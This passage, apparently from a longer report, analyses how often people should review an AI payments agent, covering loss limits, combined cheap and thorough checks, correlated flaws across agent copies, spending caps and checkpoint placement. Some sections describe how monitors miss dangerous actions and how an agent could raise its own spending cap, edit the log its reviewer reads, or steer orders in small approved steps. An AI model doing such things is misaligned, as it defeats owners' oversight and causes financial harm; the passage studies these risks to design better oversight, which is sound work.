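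In this study, "checking" meant only looking at the data before choosing how to analyse them, for example to see whether the body-mass figures were in valid units. It did not include reviewing a finished answer. For the payments agent, the equivalent would be looking for duplicate invoices before paying any of them.

Since the researchers did not assign the amount of checking, something else may explain the association. For instance, each agent kept a notebook from task to task, and one that wrote good notes early on might both check more and make fewer mistakes. Checking also fell from 83% of the first ten tasks to 68% of the last ten, while the error rate went from 31% to 29%. If checking were the main thing keeping errors down, one would expect the error rate to have risen. Checking may still have helped, because the tasks changed and the agents may have learned from their notes, which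 could have offset the effect of checking less.

If the association is causal, having every agent check as often as the quarter that check most would prevent about 7% of wrong or missing answers (confidence interval 0% to 14%). An experiment that assigned some agents to check more would show whether it is causal. The closest so far is the small *FIRE* study, in which agents required to verify their work every time passed no more attempts than agents that weren't.

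### Combining cheap and thorough checks

A quick check can be used to select actions for a more careful one. Auto mode runs a fast filter on every action and a slower check only on the actions the filter flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 dangerous ones from real sessions. The filter alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, because a dangerous action now got through if either stage approved it.

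That tradeoff makes sense for a check on every action, because constant false alarms would make the agent useless. To catch more errors, the owner needs the thorough reviewer to look at all the work, including what the first check has passed.

Suppose a cheap check costs a and always catches a fraction r of errors but never the rest, while a thorough review costs c and catches everything. With a cheap check every t human-hours and a thorough review every T, the cost per human-hour is approximately

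a/t + c/T + λd(rt/2 + (1 − r)T/2)

The two intervals can be chosen separately. The best are t = √(2a/(λdr)) and T = √(2c/(λd(1 − r))). Adding the cheap check to the thorough one saves money if

a/c < (1 − s)/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − r).

For the payments agent, with damage of $100 per human-hour, consider a $2 automatic check that catches 60% of errors:

| Checks | Intervals (human-hours) | Checks and damage per 40 human-hours |
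|---|---|---|
| Thorough only | 5.9 | $816 |
| Cheap only | 1.4 | $1,224 |
| Both | 1.4 and 9.3 | $631 |

The table understates the cost of using the cheap check alone, because the errors that check can't detect remain after the job ends and keep costing money. Using both checks costs 23% less than using thorough reviews alone, and the accountant has to review the work only about every nine human-hours. The combination would still save money if the cheap check cost up to $13.50. If that check caught only 30% of errors, it would have to cost less than about $5.30 for the combination to save money.

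A cheap check can also help the owner meet the five-hour deadline. If it runs every human-hour and catches 60% of errors, the accountant has to catch at least seven eighths of the remaining 40%. If each review detects an error with probability 0.7, two reviews in every five human-hours are enough. The job then needs 16 reviews and 40 cheap checks, which cost $1,040 in total instead of $1,440.

This assumes the accountant catches errors the software misses as reliably as other errors. Anthropic's testers did not, and students with a computer aid stopped noticing things the aid didn't flag. If the accountant's detection rate for those errors were 0.5, the owner would again need three reviews in every five human-hours, and the cheap checks would add $80 to the bill without reducing the number of reviews.

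## Setting the interval from a limit on loss

The interval with the lowest average cost can still put more money at risk than the owner can afford to lose. If each error diverts $100 of payments per human-hour until someone catches it, and reviews catch every error, the cheapest interval is 5.9 human-hours. In that time, the agent sends out $11,800. An unusually bad error, such as a scrambled supplier list, could misdirect all of it, but the owner can afford to lose only $10,000. If such errors are rare, they barely change the average cost.

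The owner can instead start from a limit on loss and work back to the interval. The limit can be a maximum, an average or a probability. The calculations below assume that payments take effect immediately, that the agent waits during each review and that reviews catch every error.

### A maximum loss

Let v be the value of the payments the agent makes per human-hour, and L the most the owner can lose. After T human-hours the exposure is vT, which must not exceed L, so

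T ≤ L/v = 10,000/2,000 = 5 human-hours.

This formula doesn't include the hazard rate, so the limit is the same for careful and careless agents. The owner can therefore use it before any trial.

This calculation holds only if $2,000 is the most the agent can pay out in an hour, because a single $12,000 invoice would break the limit. If the agent does another two human-hours of work while it waits for the accountant, the interval has to shrink to three. The calculation also holds only if the payments themselves are the whole loss, and an unpaid supplier might stop delivering and cost the company far more.

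The assumption that reviews catch every error matters most. If the accountant misses some errors, an error can go undetected through any number of reviews, so no interval guarantees a maximum loss. The owner can only make a loss above the limit unlikely, for instance by scheduling several reviews in every five human-hours of work.

### An average loss

Suppose the owner wants to lose no more than $200 per interval on average. Call this limit E. The chance of a serious error in a short interval is about λT. If an error costs the whole exposure, vT, the expected loss is about λvT², and the longest interval that meets the limit is

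T = √(E/(λv)) = √(200/(0.0347 × 2,000)) = 1.7 human-hours.

Assuming that an error costs the whole exposure is pessimistic. An error that misdirects only the payments made after it would cost about half the exposure on average, which would allow an interval of 2.4 human-hours. An error that affects one supplier would usually cost much less.

With an interval of 1.7 human-hours, the owner loses $3,400 in about 6% of intervals and nothing in the rest, which averages to about $200 per interval.

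### A probability of error

The owner could also require that the chance of a serious error in any interval be at most 1%:

1 − e^(−λT) ≤ 0.01

T ≤ −ln(0.99)/λ = 0.29 human-hours, or 17 minutes.

This limit doesn't depend on the size of the loss. An interval of 17 minutes exposes only $580, and the limit would be just as strict if it exposed $5.80. That makes sense for errors that are unacceptable at any amount, such as paying a company under sanctions. It is a strange limit for ordinary payments, because the owner would spend about $8,300 on reviews to guard against losses of $580 at a time.

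The three intervals differ partly because the three limits are not equally strict. An interval of five human-hours has an expected loss of about $1,600 and a 16% chance of a serious error, so an owner who would accept those figures could use it under any of the limits.

### What a wrong error rate does to each limit

A trial of 30 batches left the half-life anywhere between eight and 51 human-hours. The effect of that uncertainty depends on the limit:

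| Limit per interval | Formula | Interval | If the half-life is 8 to 51 human-hours | If payments per hour are halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of at most $10,000 | L/v | 5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Average loss of $200 | √(E/(λv)) | 1.7 hours | 1.1 to 2.7 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 1% chance of a serious error | −ln(0.99)/λ | 17 minutes | 7 to 44 minutes | 17 minutes |

If the owner plans with a half-life of 20 human-hours and the true figure is eight, the average loss at an interval of 1.7 human-hours is about $470 instead of $200. The chance of an error in 17 minutes is 2.5% instead of 1%.

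The shape of the hazard curve matters even more for the probability limit, since nobody has measured 99% horizons well. If each interval starts fresh and follows the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, the interval for the probability limit falls from 17 minutes to about one minute. Under the same assumptions, the interval for an average loss of $200 falls only from 1.7 human-hours to just under one human-hour. An owner with little data should therefore be wary of any limit that relies on a very small probability.

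### From one interval to the whole job

These limits apply to a single interval, but the payments job has many. With reviews every five human-hours, each interval has a 15.9% chance of a serious error. If that error costs the full $10,000, the expected loss is $1,591 per interval and about $12,700 over the job's eight intervals. With reviews every 1.7 human-hours, there are about 23.5 intervals, each with an expected loss of up to $200, for a total of up to about $4,700. These figures cover only the first pass through the work, and the agent may misdirect some payments again when it redoes them.

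The job as a whole can also lose more than the maximum loss per interval. If the owner carries on after each loss, two bad intervals out of eight are enough to lose $20,000. The chance of losing more than $10,000 over the job is 37%. With 24 reviews it would be about 4%, because four intervals would have to go wrong.

Limiting the chance of error in each interval does not change the chance of at least one serious error over the whole job, which stays at 75% however often the accountant reviews the work. To lower that chance to 1%, the owner would need an agent with a half-life of about 2,760 human-hours.

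An owner who cares about the whole job should therefore set the limit for the whole job. For an average, multiplying the expected loss per interval by the number of intervals in W human-hours gives

(W/T) × λvT² = λvWT.

To keep the job's expected loss to $2,000, the principal must check every 2,000/(0.0347 × 2,000 × 40) hours, or 43 minutes, and spend about $3,300 on reviews. This interval is inversely proportional to the error rate λ, so misestimating λ changes it more than it changes the interval set from a limit on average loss per interval. It also gets shorter as the job gets longer.

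If the $10,000 is a maximum for the whole job, the owner can treat it as a budget. Each loss reduces the budget, and the agent stops when the remainder is less than another interval could lose. The job then can't lose more than $10,000, but it may not get finished. If each bad interval loses everything at risk in it and the agent has to redo it, the chance of finishing is 25% with five-hour intervals, 58% with two-and-a-half-hour intervals and 98% with one-hour intervals.

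### The cheapest interval and the permitted one

The owner now has two intervals, the one that costs least and the longest one the limit permits, and should use the shorter. If the least costly interval is within the limit, a longer one only costs more. If it is beyond the limit, costs fall as the interval lengthens up to the limit, so the longest permitted interval is the least costly one the owner can choose.

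When rework was the only cost, the cheapest interval was 12.7 human-hours. Once the agent sends payments without waiting for a review, the $10,000 limit on loss caps the interval at five human-hours. If errors divert $100 per human-hour, the cheapest interval without the limit is 5.9 human-hours, with reviews and damage costing $816 over the job. Shortening the interval to five lowers the owner's exposure and adds $11, for a total of $827. An owner who could bear a loss of only $2,000 would need a review every human-hour, which would raise the total to about $2,470.

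Five human-hours is only an upper limit. If every serious error cost the whole exposure, the silent-error rule would apply with lost payments in place of rework, and the cheapest interval would be √(c/(λv)), or 0.93 human-hours. Reviews and losses over the job would then average about $5,100, compared with $13,200 at five-hour intervals. The limit permits an owner to risk $10,000 eight times, but the lower average cost is a good reason to check more often.

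So the owner needs to estimate what fraction of the exposure a typical error destroys. If an error destroys all of it, the cheapest interval is less than a fifth as long as the permitted one. If an error diverts $100 per human-hour from the moment it occurs, it destroys only about a fortieth of the exposure on average, and the cheapest interval is longer than the permitted one.

### When averages mislead

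#### Rare, very large losses

Suppose the owner compares two ways of running the payments for a week. Plan A has a 10% chance of losing $2,000, and plan B has a 1% chance of losing $20,000. Both lose $200 on average, but only plan B can lose more than the owner can bear.

Banks and investment firms make such comparisons with a standard measure called value at risk. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines the 95% value at risk as the lowest amount that, with 95% probability, the loss will not exceed. It is $2,000 for plan A and zero for plan B, which loses nothing 99% of the time. Plan B therefore looks safer by this measure, even though it could ruin the owner.

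*Conditional value at risk* avoids this by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases. With plan A, the loss is $2,000 in all of those cases, so the average is also $2,000. With plan B, the loss is $20,000 in a fifth of them and zero in the rest, so the average is $4,000. The original definition assumed that losses vary smoothly. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended it to losses that take only a few values, as they do here.

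Value at risk can also be zero for every interval but not for the whole job. With a review every human-hour, each interval has a 3.4% chance of a $2,000 loss, so its 95% value at risk is zero. For the job's 40 intervals together, it is $6,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev list among the measure's flaws that the risk of a combination can exceed the sum of the risks of its parts.

For the whole payments job, if an error costs the full exposure, the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes is about $36,000 with eight reviews and $13,600 with 24. An owner could limit this figure instead of the average loss across all outcomes. Getting enough data to estimate it is difficult, because the worst 5% of a 30-batch trial is one or two batches.

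#### Losses that end the business

An average over many jobs is of little use to an owner whose company could fail before finishing them. If one bad five-hour interval would bankrupt the company, it has a 25% chance of surviving one 40-hour job and a 6% chance of surviving two.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all machine learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. Theorists usually judge a learning program by whether its average performance approaches the best possible, which allows any number of serious mistakes along the way. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, because the agent has to survive every round.

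The two standards can give opposite results. Suppose an agent's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1/2 in its first interval, 1/3 in its second, 1/4 in its third and so on. By the 99th interval the risk has fallen to 1%, and the average so far has fallen steadily to about 4%. But the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all 99 intervals is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100, which is 1%.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They also show that the agent can ask less and less often, while its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is about as safe in similar ones. The agent then acts alone in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones.

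The second condition is doubtful for payments, because a forged invoice may look almost exactly like a real one. The agent also does no better than its mentor, so an accountant who falls for forgeries would teach it to do the same. But the result does show why, when a loss could end the business, the agent has to ask before it acts rather than have its work reviewed afterward.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) distinguishes limiting the probability of a single catastrophe from limiting the total amount of irreversible damage. Losses from misdirected payments add up, so a company's owner can use the expected total loss as long as the company can absorb it. Once the next loss could close the company, its chance of survival matters more than the expected total.

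#### Many agents with the same flaw

Suppose the owner runs ten copies of the payments agent at once, each paying out $2,000 per human-hour. If their errors are independent, all ten will rarely fail together, but if a software update makes them all misread the same invoice format, they will all lose money at the same time. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the shared flaw makes the worst case far more likely.

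For N agents with equal risks and a correlation of ρ between the losses of any two, the standard deviation of the total loss is √(1 + (N − 1)ρ) times what it would be if the losses were independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of 0.70 between the errors of copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B answering questions with two possible answers. By the formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. When ten of them traded on a simulated market, they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone at 70.2%.

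If payment errors had the same correlation, the total loss from ten agents would vary 2.7 times as much as with independent errors. This is only an illustration, because the correlation comes from trick questions for small models, which have little in common with invoices.

Using different models helps somewhat. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between models from different families, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. But the benefit may shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

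Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both succeed on easy items and fail on hard ones will agree more than a simple calculation for independent models predicts, even if nothing else connects them. The owner's exposure is the same either way, because ten agents that fail on the same difficult invoices lose the money together. But the remedy depends on the cause, since a second model helps with a flaw in the first, while difficult invoices should go to a person.

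A cautious principal adds up the exposure of every agent that could share a flaw. Ten agents together pay out $20,000 per human-hour, so the $10,000 limit allows each agent half a human-hour between reviews.

Staggering the reviews may give nearly the same protection at a tenth of the cost. If each agent is reviewed every five human-hours, and the accountant reviews a different one every half hour of the agents' work, a flaw that appears in all ten at once will show up within half an hour. The loss by then is at most $10,000, compared with up to $100,000 if the accountant reviewed all ten together every five hours. This works only if the owner recognises that the problem is shared and stops every agent. Staggering also doesn't help with a flaw that appears in only some agents' work, or with ten separate errors.

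Insurance could raise the loss the owner can bear, but insurers also worry about shared flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a single failure at an AI supplier.

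*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), raises the same concern about the small number of companies that supply the underlying models. According to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the report's scenario for a severe event involves about $100 billion in direct losses. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, so it gains from such worries. Kalinich also co-wrote its report, so these warnings are not independent. Still, Rosanes notes that some insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from their policies, so the owner should read the policy before counting its cover as part of L.

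### Capping the exposure instead

Exposure is the rate of payment multiplied by the length of the interval, so the owner can lower it by reducing either one. If the agent could pay out only $1,000 per human-hour, the $10,000 limit would allow ten human-hours between reviews instead of five. The interval for an average loss of $200 would grow only 1.4 times, because it depends on the square root of the payment rate. The interval for a 1% chance of error would stay at 17 minutes, since smaller payments don't make the agent more accurate.

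A simpler cap covers the total between reviews. The bank could block any payment that would take the agent's total above $10,000, then allow another $10,000 after the accountant has reviewed the work. The owner then doesn't have to predict how much the agent will pay out in an hour, and an invoice for $12,000 needs separate approval. The bank or another system outside the agent's control has to enforce the cap, because an agent that makes mistaken payments could also miscount its spending.

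Restricting what the agent can change works in a similar way. Suppose three quarters of the money goes to existing suppliers, and the agent can't edit their bank details. A wrong account number can then divert at most $500 per human-hour, so the $10,000 limit allows 20 human-hours between reviews for that kind of error. The agent could still pay an existing supplier twice, but a supplier who wants to keep the company's business will probably return the money.

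The most cautious restriction is to require approval for every payment. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay merchants, launched in November 2026 with this rule. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that the rule will not and should not last, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes checkout faster. Many companies still place similar checks on payments made by people. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), 57% of surveyed chief financial officers required two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments.

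A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose but doesn't ensure that it buys the right things. Wagman imagines an agent that has $5,000 to spend on a family holiday and books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. In a business example from PYMNTS, a company approves a renewal with one supplier, but its agent accepts a cheaper quote from another, a purchase that is under the limit but that nobody authorised.

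The owner should therefore set a cap at an amount the company can afford to lose entirely. A cap also limits only the payments made under it. If the agent cancels an insurance policy or agrees to a five-year contract, the loss may be many times what it spent that day.

### A working example from disaster planning

Organisations already decide how often to back up their data based on how much of it they can tolerate losing. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls this limit the *recovery point objective*, the point in time before a failure to which an organisation must be able to recover its data. If that point is four hours before the failure, the latest usable backup must never be more than four hours old.

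NIST bases this objective on how much data loss the organisation's work can tolerate. It also advises setting the minimum frequency of backups according to how critical the data are and how often new information arrives. These correspond to L and v in the formula for a maximum loss. If a company receives 500 orders an hour and its staff could reconstruct at most 2,000 from emails and phone records, it needs a backup at least every four hours. As with the payments agent, the calculation doesn't use the chance of a failure, which helps because few organisations know how often their data centre will fail.

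NIST keeps this limit separate from the *recovery time objective*, the longest a system can be unavailable before the effects become unacceptable. In one of its illustrations, a department can manage without invoice processing for 72 hours. The same department might not be able to tolerate losing even an hour of payment records, because it would no longer know whom it had paid. For delegated work, the corresponding limits are how long the owner can wait for an error to be corrected and how much work the error can affect.

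NIST also weighs costs when setting the recovery time. Its guide plots the cost of a disruption, which rises the longer it lasts, against the cost of the recovery system, which falls if a slower recovery is acceptable. It recommends the point where the curves cross. In Young's rule for checkpoints, the total time lost is also lowest where the two curves cross, but that is because of their shapes. With other shapes, the lowest total can be elsewhere.

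The analogy with delegation has limits. A backup restores lost records but can't bring back a payment, and a backup of a wrong supplier list is also wrong. The order of the decisions does carry over. The organisation first decides how much loss it can tolerate and then buys a backup system that meets that limit, much as auditors decide how large an error they can tolerate before they choose how much to check.

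### When no small number of decisions matters much

If the exposure between checks is small compared with everything at stake, a principal can mostly ignore single errors and concentrate on average performance. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this idea precise in *Low stakes alignment* (2021), a post about AI systems that people keep retraining on new data. A situation is *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions and only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system.

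In the formal version, ρ is the most that one decision can change the eventual outcome, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. The delay k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take account of a given one. The product ρk is the total damage the system can do before anyone corrects it, which corresponds to the payments agent's exposure. If the agent makes 20 payments of $100 per human-hour and the accountant reviews them every five human-hours, ρ is $100, k is 100 and ρk is $10,000.

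The aim is to keep the system's total shortfall from an ideal one, over n decisions, within a constant multiple of ρk√n. Making four times as many decisions only doubles this limit, so the allowed average shortfall per decision halves. Christiano argues that ordinary retraining should roughly achieve this if the people doing it can judge decisions correctly. The system may do badly for a while in a new kind of situation, but its mistakes do little harm and the next round of training corrects them.

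The payments job shows how long "a long period" can be. With the constant set to 1, the permitted shortfall over its 800 payments would be 10,000 × √800, or about $283,000. The whole job pays out only $80,000, so the limit has no effect. The permitted shortfall falls below the total paid out only after 10,000 payments, or more than twelve such jobs. Halving the interval would halve k and reduce that number to 2,500 payments. An exposure the owner can bear may therefore still be too large for averages to be a safe guide over a single job.

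Christiano proposed the condition to isolate the research problem of finding a good goal to train AI systems towards. He did not argue that real situations satisfy it, and relying on it in practice would be risky.

The condition requires that the system can't quickly corrupt its own training or take control away from people. If the payments agent can raise its own spending cap or edit the log that the accountant reads, a single such change can break the condition, because it removes the limit on everything the agent does afterwards. ρ is then no longer $100, even though every payment is still small. An owner who wants low stakes has to prevent the agent from changing those controls.

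Copies of a model share its flaws, so a decision that is minor in one company may not be minor when copies make it in 100,000 companies on the same day. Each owner would correctly measure a small exposure for their own company, but the relevant k counts the decisions that all the copies make until someone corrects the model.

Progress on the low-stakes problem doesn't remove these difficulties. A reader later argued in a comment on the post that existing training methods have largely solved that problem, and that many scenarios of AI disaster now involve a deceptive system acting abruptly and irreversibly. If that is right, most of the remaining danger is in situations where the condition fails.

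Christiano also warned that low stakes don't guarantee safety. Even if a society had so many safeguards that any large change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, things could go badly wrong if people couldn't understand what each piece was for. A shorter interval doesn't help, because the reviewer gets smaller pieces that are no easier to judge. In the payments case, an agent might move the company's orders, a few at a time, to a supplier that will later raise its prices. The accountant would approve every payment, because each would be correct and well within the $10,000 limit.

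## Where in a task to place the checks

An owner who has decided on eight reviews still has to decide where in the job to put them. The intervals calculated so far divide the work evenly, which makes sense if every stretch is equally risky, equally hard to review and equally easy to undo. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. An agent that misreads its instructions in the first minute can waste all the work that follows, and the only irreversible step may come last.

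### How people repair an agent's work

The simulations in *When Should Users Check?* showed that checks can be too rare or too frequent. The paper also studied how eight people dealt with an agent's mistakes. Each person supervised agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the five tasks they checked only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked doing so.

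Most participants worked in the same way. They checked the final result, and if it was wrong, they diagnosed the problem by reading the agent's history from the beginning until they found the first bad step. They then told the agent how to correct that step, and the agent redid the work from there. Of 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In five trials participants missed an error, and in two they preferred to repair the file themselves.

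### Choosing checkpoints step by step

The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses the checkpoints that minimize expected time. Its inputs are the probability that the agent gets each step right and the time needed to confirm a result, inspect one past step and redo one step. The model assumes that one wrong step spoils all later ones and that a check always reveals an error. The time spent explaining a correction doesn't affect the choice of checkpoints, because every error needs an explanation wherever the checks are.

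The calculation works backwards from the end of the task. For example, suppose a task has four steps, in which the agent reads a new supplier's invoice, matches it to an order, stores the bank details and drafts the payment. The agent gets each step right 80% of the time, a rate chosen for convenience that is far worse than our payments agent's. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one minute.

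If a check after g steps reveals that step m was the first wrong one, the owner spends m minutes finding it and the agent spends g − m + 1 minutes redoing the work up to the checkpoint. That adds up to g + 1 minutes wherever the error is. Let F1 be the expected time when one step remains, F2 when two remain, and so on, leaving out the agent's first pass through the work. With one step left,

F1 = 1 + 0.2 × (2 + F1)

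F1 appears on both sides because the redone step may be wrong again. Solving gives 1.75 minutes.

With two steps left, checking after each would take 2 × 1.75 = 3.5 minutes. A single check at the end gives

F2 = 1 + 0.2 × (3 + F2) + 0.16 × (3 + F1)

where 0.2 is the chance that the first of the two steps is wrong, and 0.16 the chance that only the second is. The result is 2.95 minutes, so one check is better. With three steps left, one check at the end is again best, though only just, at 4.56 minutes.

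For the whole job, the owner compares four positions for the first check. If it comes after step 2, both steps are right with probability 0.64 and two steps remain, so

F4 = 1 + 0.64 × F2 + 0.2 × (3 + F4) + 0.16 × (3 + F3) = 5.87 minutes.

| First check after step | Expected time for checks and repairs (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.31 |
| 2 | 5.87 |
| 3 | 6.19 |
| 4 | 6.55 |

The best plan is to check after steps 2 and 4. Checking every step would take 7 minutes.

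The method is more useful when the steps differ, because equal steps give equal gaps between checks here. If the agent gets the first step right only 60% of the time and the others 90%, the best plan is to check after step 1 and again at the end. That takes 5.6 minutes, compared with 6.9 for a single check at the end. If the last step is the 60% one instead, the best place for the extra check is after step 3, but it saves less (5.6 minutes against 6.0).

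The researchers found the same behaviour in simulations of a 16-step image-editing task. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around them. When all steps were equally reliable, the best plan checked nearly every step if the agent's accuracy per step was 70% or lower. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% a single check at the end was enough. Even at 99%, the agent has a 15% chance of making at least one error in 16 steps. A single final check is best only because the model measures loss in time, and a mistake adds a few minutes of rework.

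The payments owner can also put more reviews where errors are more likely. In the earlier example, the half-life is five human-hours for payments to new suppliers and 215 for existing ones, with half the job of each kind. If each error diverts $100 per human-hour until a review, and reviews catch everything, the square-root rule gives an interval of 2.9 human-hours for new suppliers and 19 for existing ones. The $10,000 limit on loss cuts the interval for existing suppliers to five. Reviews and damage then come to about $1,070 for the job, compared with about $1,170 for the best single interval, 4.1 human-hours. Without the limit, the owner could reduce the total to $940, so the limit removes more than half of the saving from using separate intervals.

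### Testing the schedule on people

The researchers then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. With the checkpoints, average completion time fell from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.54%. People spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing, and the agent had less to redo. Afterwards, 81% preferred the intermediate checks and 15% the single check at the end.

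Almost all of the time saved by intermediate checks came from tasks with early errors. The checks reduced total time by about 29% when the error was in an early step and by about 2% when it was in the middle, but increased total time by 4.5% when the error was late.

The 13.54% time saving is probably too high for everyday use. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, and the comparison appears to use only those six. At the agent accuracy assumed in the study, about a third of runs would have no error, and in those runs an intermediate check only adds time. More reliable agents would have more error-free runs. The participants' preference for intermediate checks may be more likely to carry over to everyday use, since they also said that searching a long history for a mistake was confusing, and completion times reflect that confusion only in part.

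Participants sometimes misjudged where they needed checks. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few interruptions, but the agent often failed at it.

### Why the gaps might grow

A more general argument also supports early checks. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) consider an agent that builds something, such as a report, in stages for a person who can't fully describe in advance what they want. The person has time for a fixed number of reviews. The paper's principle is that the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the work proceeds.

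The result depends on a few assumptions. The agent's work drifts further from what the person wants with each stage after a review, and the pattern is the same after every review. Each review removes a fixed share of the error in the work it covers. Later reviews take more effort because the reviewer has to read a longer draft.

To see why, suppose the reviewer looks after stage 3 and again after stage 4, so the gaps are three stages and one. Reversing their order puts the reviews after stages 1 and 4. The total error stays the same because it depends only on the lengths of the gaps, but the reviewer now reads five stages of work in total (1 + 4) instead of seven (3 + 4). The same swap reduces the reading without adding error in any schedule where a longer gap comes before a shorter one.

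Replacing a late review with an early one saves no effort if late reviews take no more effort than early ones. Luo and Ding prove that when reviews take no effort at all, the best gaps between them differ by at most one stage. If the effort per review rises steeply enough as the task goes on, the best plan is to use all the reviews at the very start.

They tested the idea on two tasks with ten stages and three reviews. In one, an AI model wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers from their titles and abstracts. In the other, it built ten web pages. Other models played the human reviewer and the judge. The reviewer could compare the work with the real section or a design document, and the judge scored the results from 1 to 10.

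| Reviews after stages | Related work: quality | Related work: tokens the reviewer read | Web pages: quality | Web pages: review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Three reviews were clearly better than none, but the experiments support the principle itself less strongly. Only the last schedule violates it, and it is an extreme case, with every review bunched at the end. The gaps in the "uniform" schedule (2, 3 and 3 stages) don't shrink either, so it also follows the principle. For related work, the last four schedules differ in quality by no more than their standard errors, so they differ meaningfully only in how much the reviewer had to read. For web pages, the reviewing load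 is defined as the sum of the stage numbers, so later reviews automatically add more to it. I'd trust the swapping argument more than the experiments, wherever its assumptions hold.

In the payments job, the accountant reviews only the payments made since the last checkpoint, so the eighth review takes little or no more work than the first, and the checks can be evenly spaced.

The principle can also fail outright, because it doesn't limit how much work follows the last review. With reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6, nobody checks the last four stages, which is the worst place to skip a review if the tenth stage is sending the report to 5,000 customers. Luo and Ding suggest adding a review at the end, but here it would have to come before the tenth stage, however short a gap that leaves. Gaps between reviews should also shrink if the agent gets less reliable as it works and a review doesn't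 reset it. Zhao's arithmetic experiments, in which risk rose within a run until a restart, suggest this can happen.

### Checks that an event sets off

To schedule checks in advance, the owner must know where the dangerous steps are. The alternative is to have the agent stop based on what happens during the work.

One obvious trigger for a check is an act that nobody can undo. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible act also narrows the corrections available later, so the loss from it includes everything the agent builds on it. If the payments agent only drafts payments for the accountant to release, the limit on loss no longer determines the interval, and the owner can use the plan that was best considering rework alone, with three batches of about 13 human-hours. But suppliers then wait longer for their money, and any error the accountant misses still gets paid.

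Some evidence suggests that such gates work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. A gate blocked deletions and reversals until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The rate of over-correction fell by about 72%, from 41.9 to 11.9. A written instruction to the agent did nearly as well, at 13.2. A gate that switched on only when the recent conversation showed signs of trouble reached 10.8, so a gate need not interrupt every destructive act to be useful. These results are pooled from only two models, GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3.

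The accountant can also review whenever payments since the last review reach a cap, which helps most when the agent pays out money unevenly. Suppose the largest invoices are due first, so the agent pays out $40,000 in the first ten human-hours and $40,000 in the remaining 30. With a review every five human-hours, exposure reaches $20,000 early on, twice what the owner can bear. With a $10,000 cap, the accountant reviews every 2.5 human-hours at first and every 7.5 later. The number of reviews is still eight and they still cost $480, but exposure never exceeds the owner's limit.

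### When a question is worth the interruption

The agent can also stop when it is unsure. The usual way to decide whether stopping is worthwhile comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted its help, then acted, asked or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value. This produces two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

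Suppose the payments agent is about to send $2,000 and believes with probability p that the account is right. A payment to the wrong account loses the $2,000, holding back a correct payment costs $50 in late fees, and a question takes $10 of the owner's time and always gets the right answer. The expected costs are

- pay: (1 − p) × $2,000
- hold: p × $50
- ask: $10.

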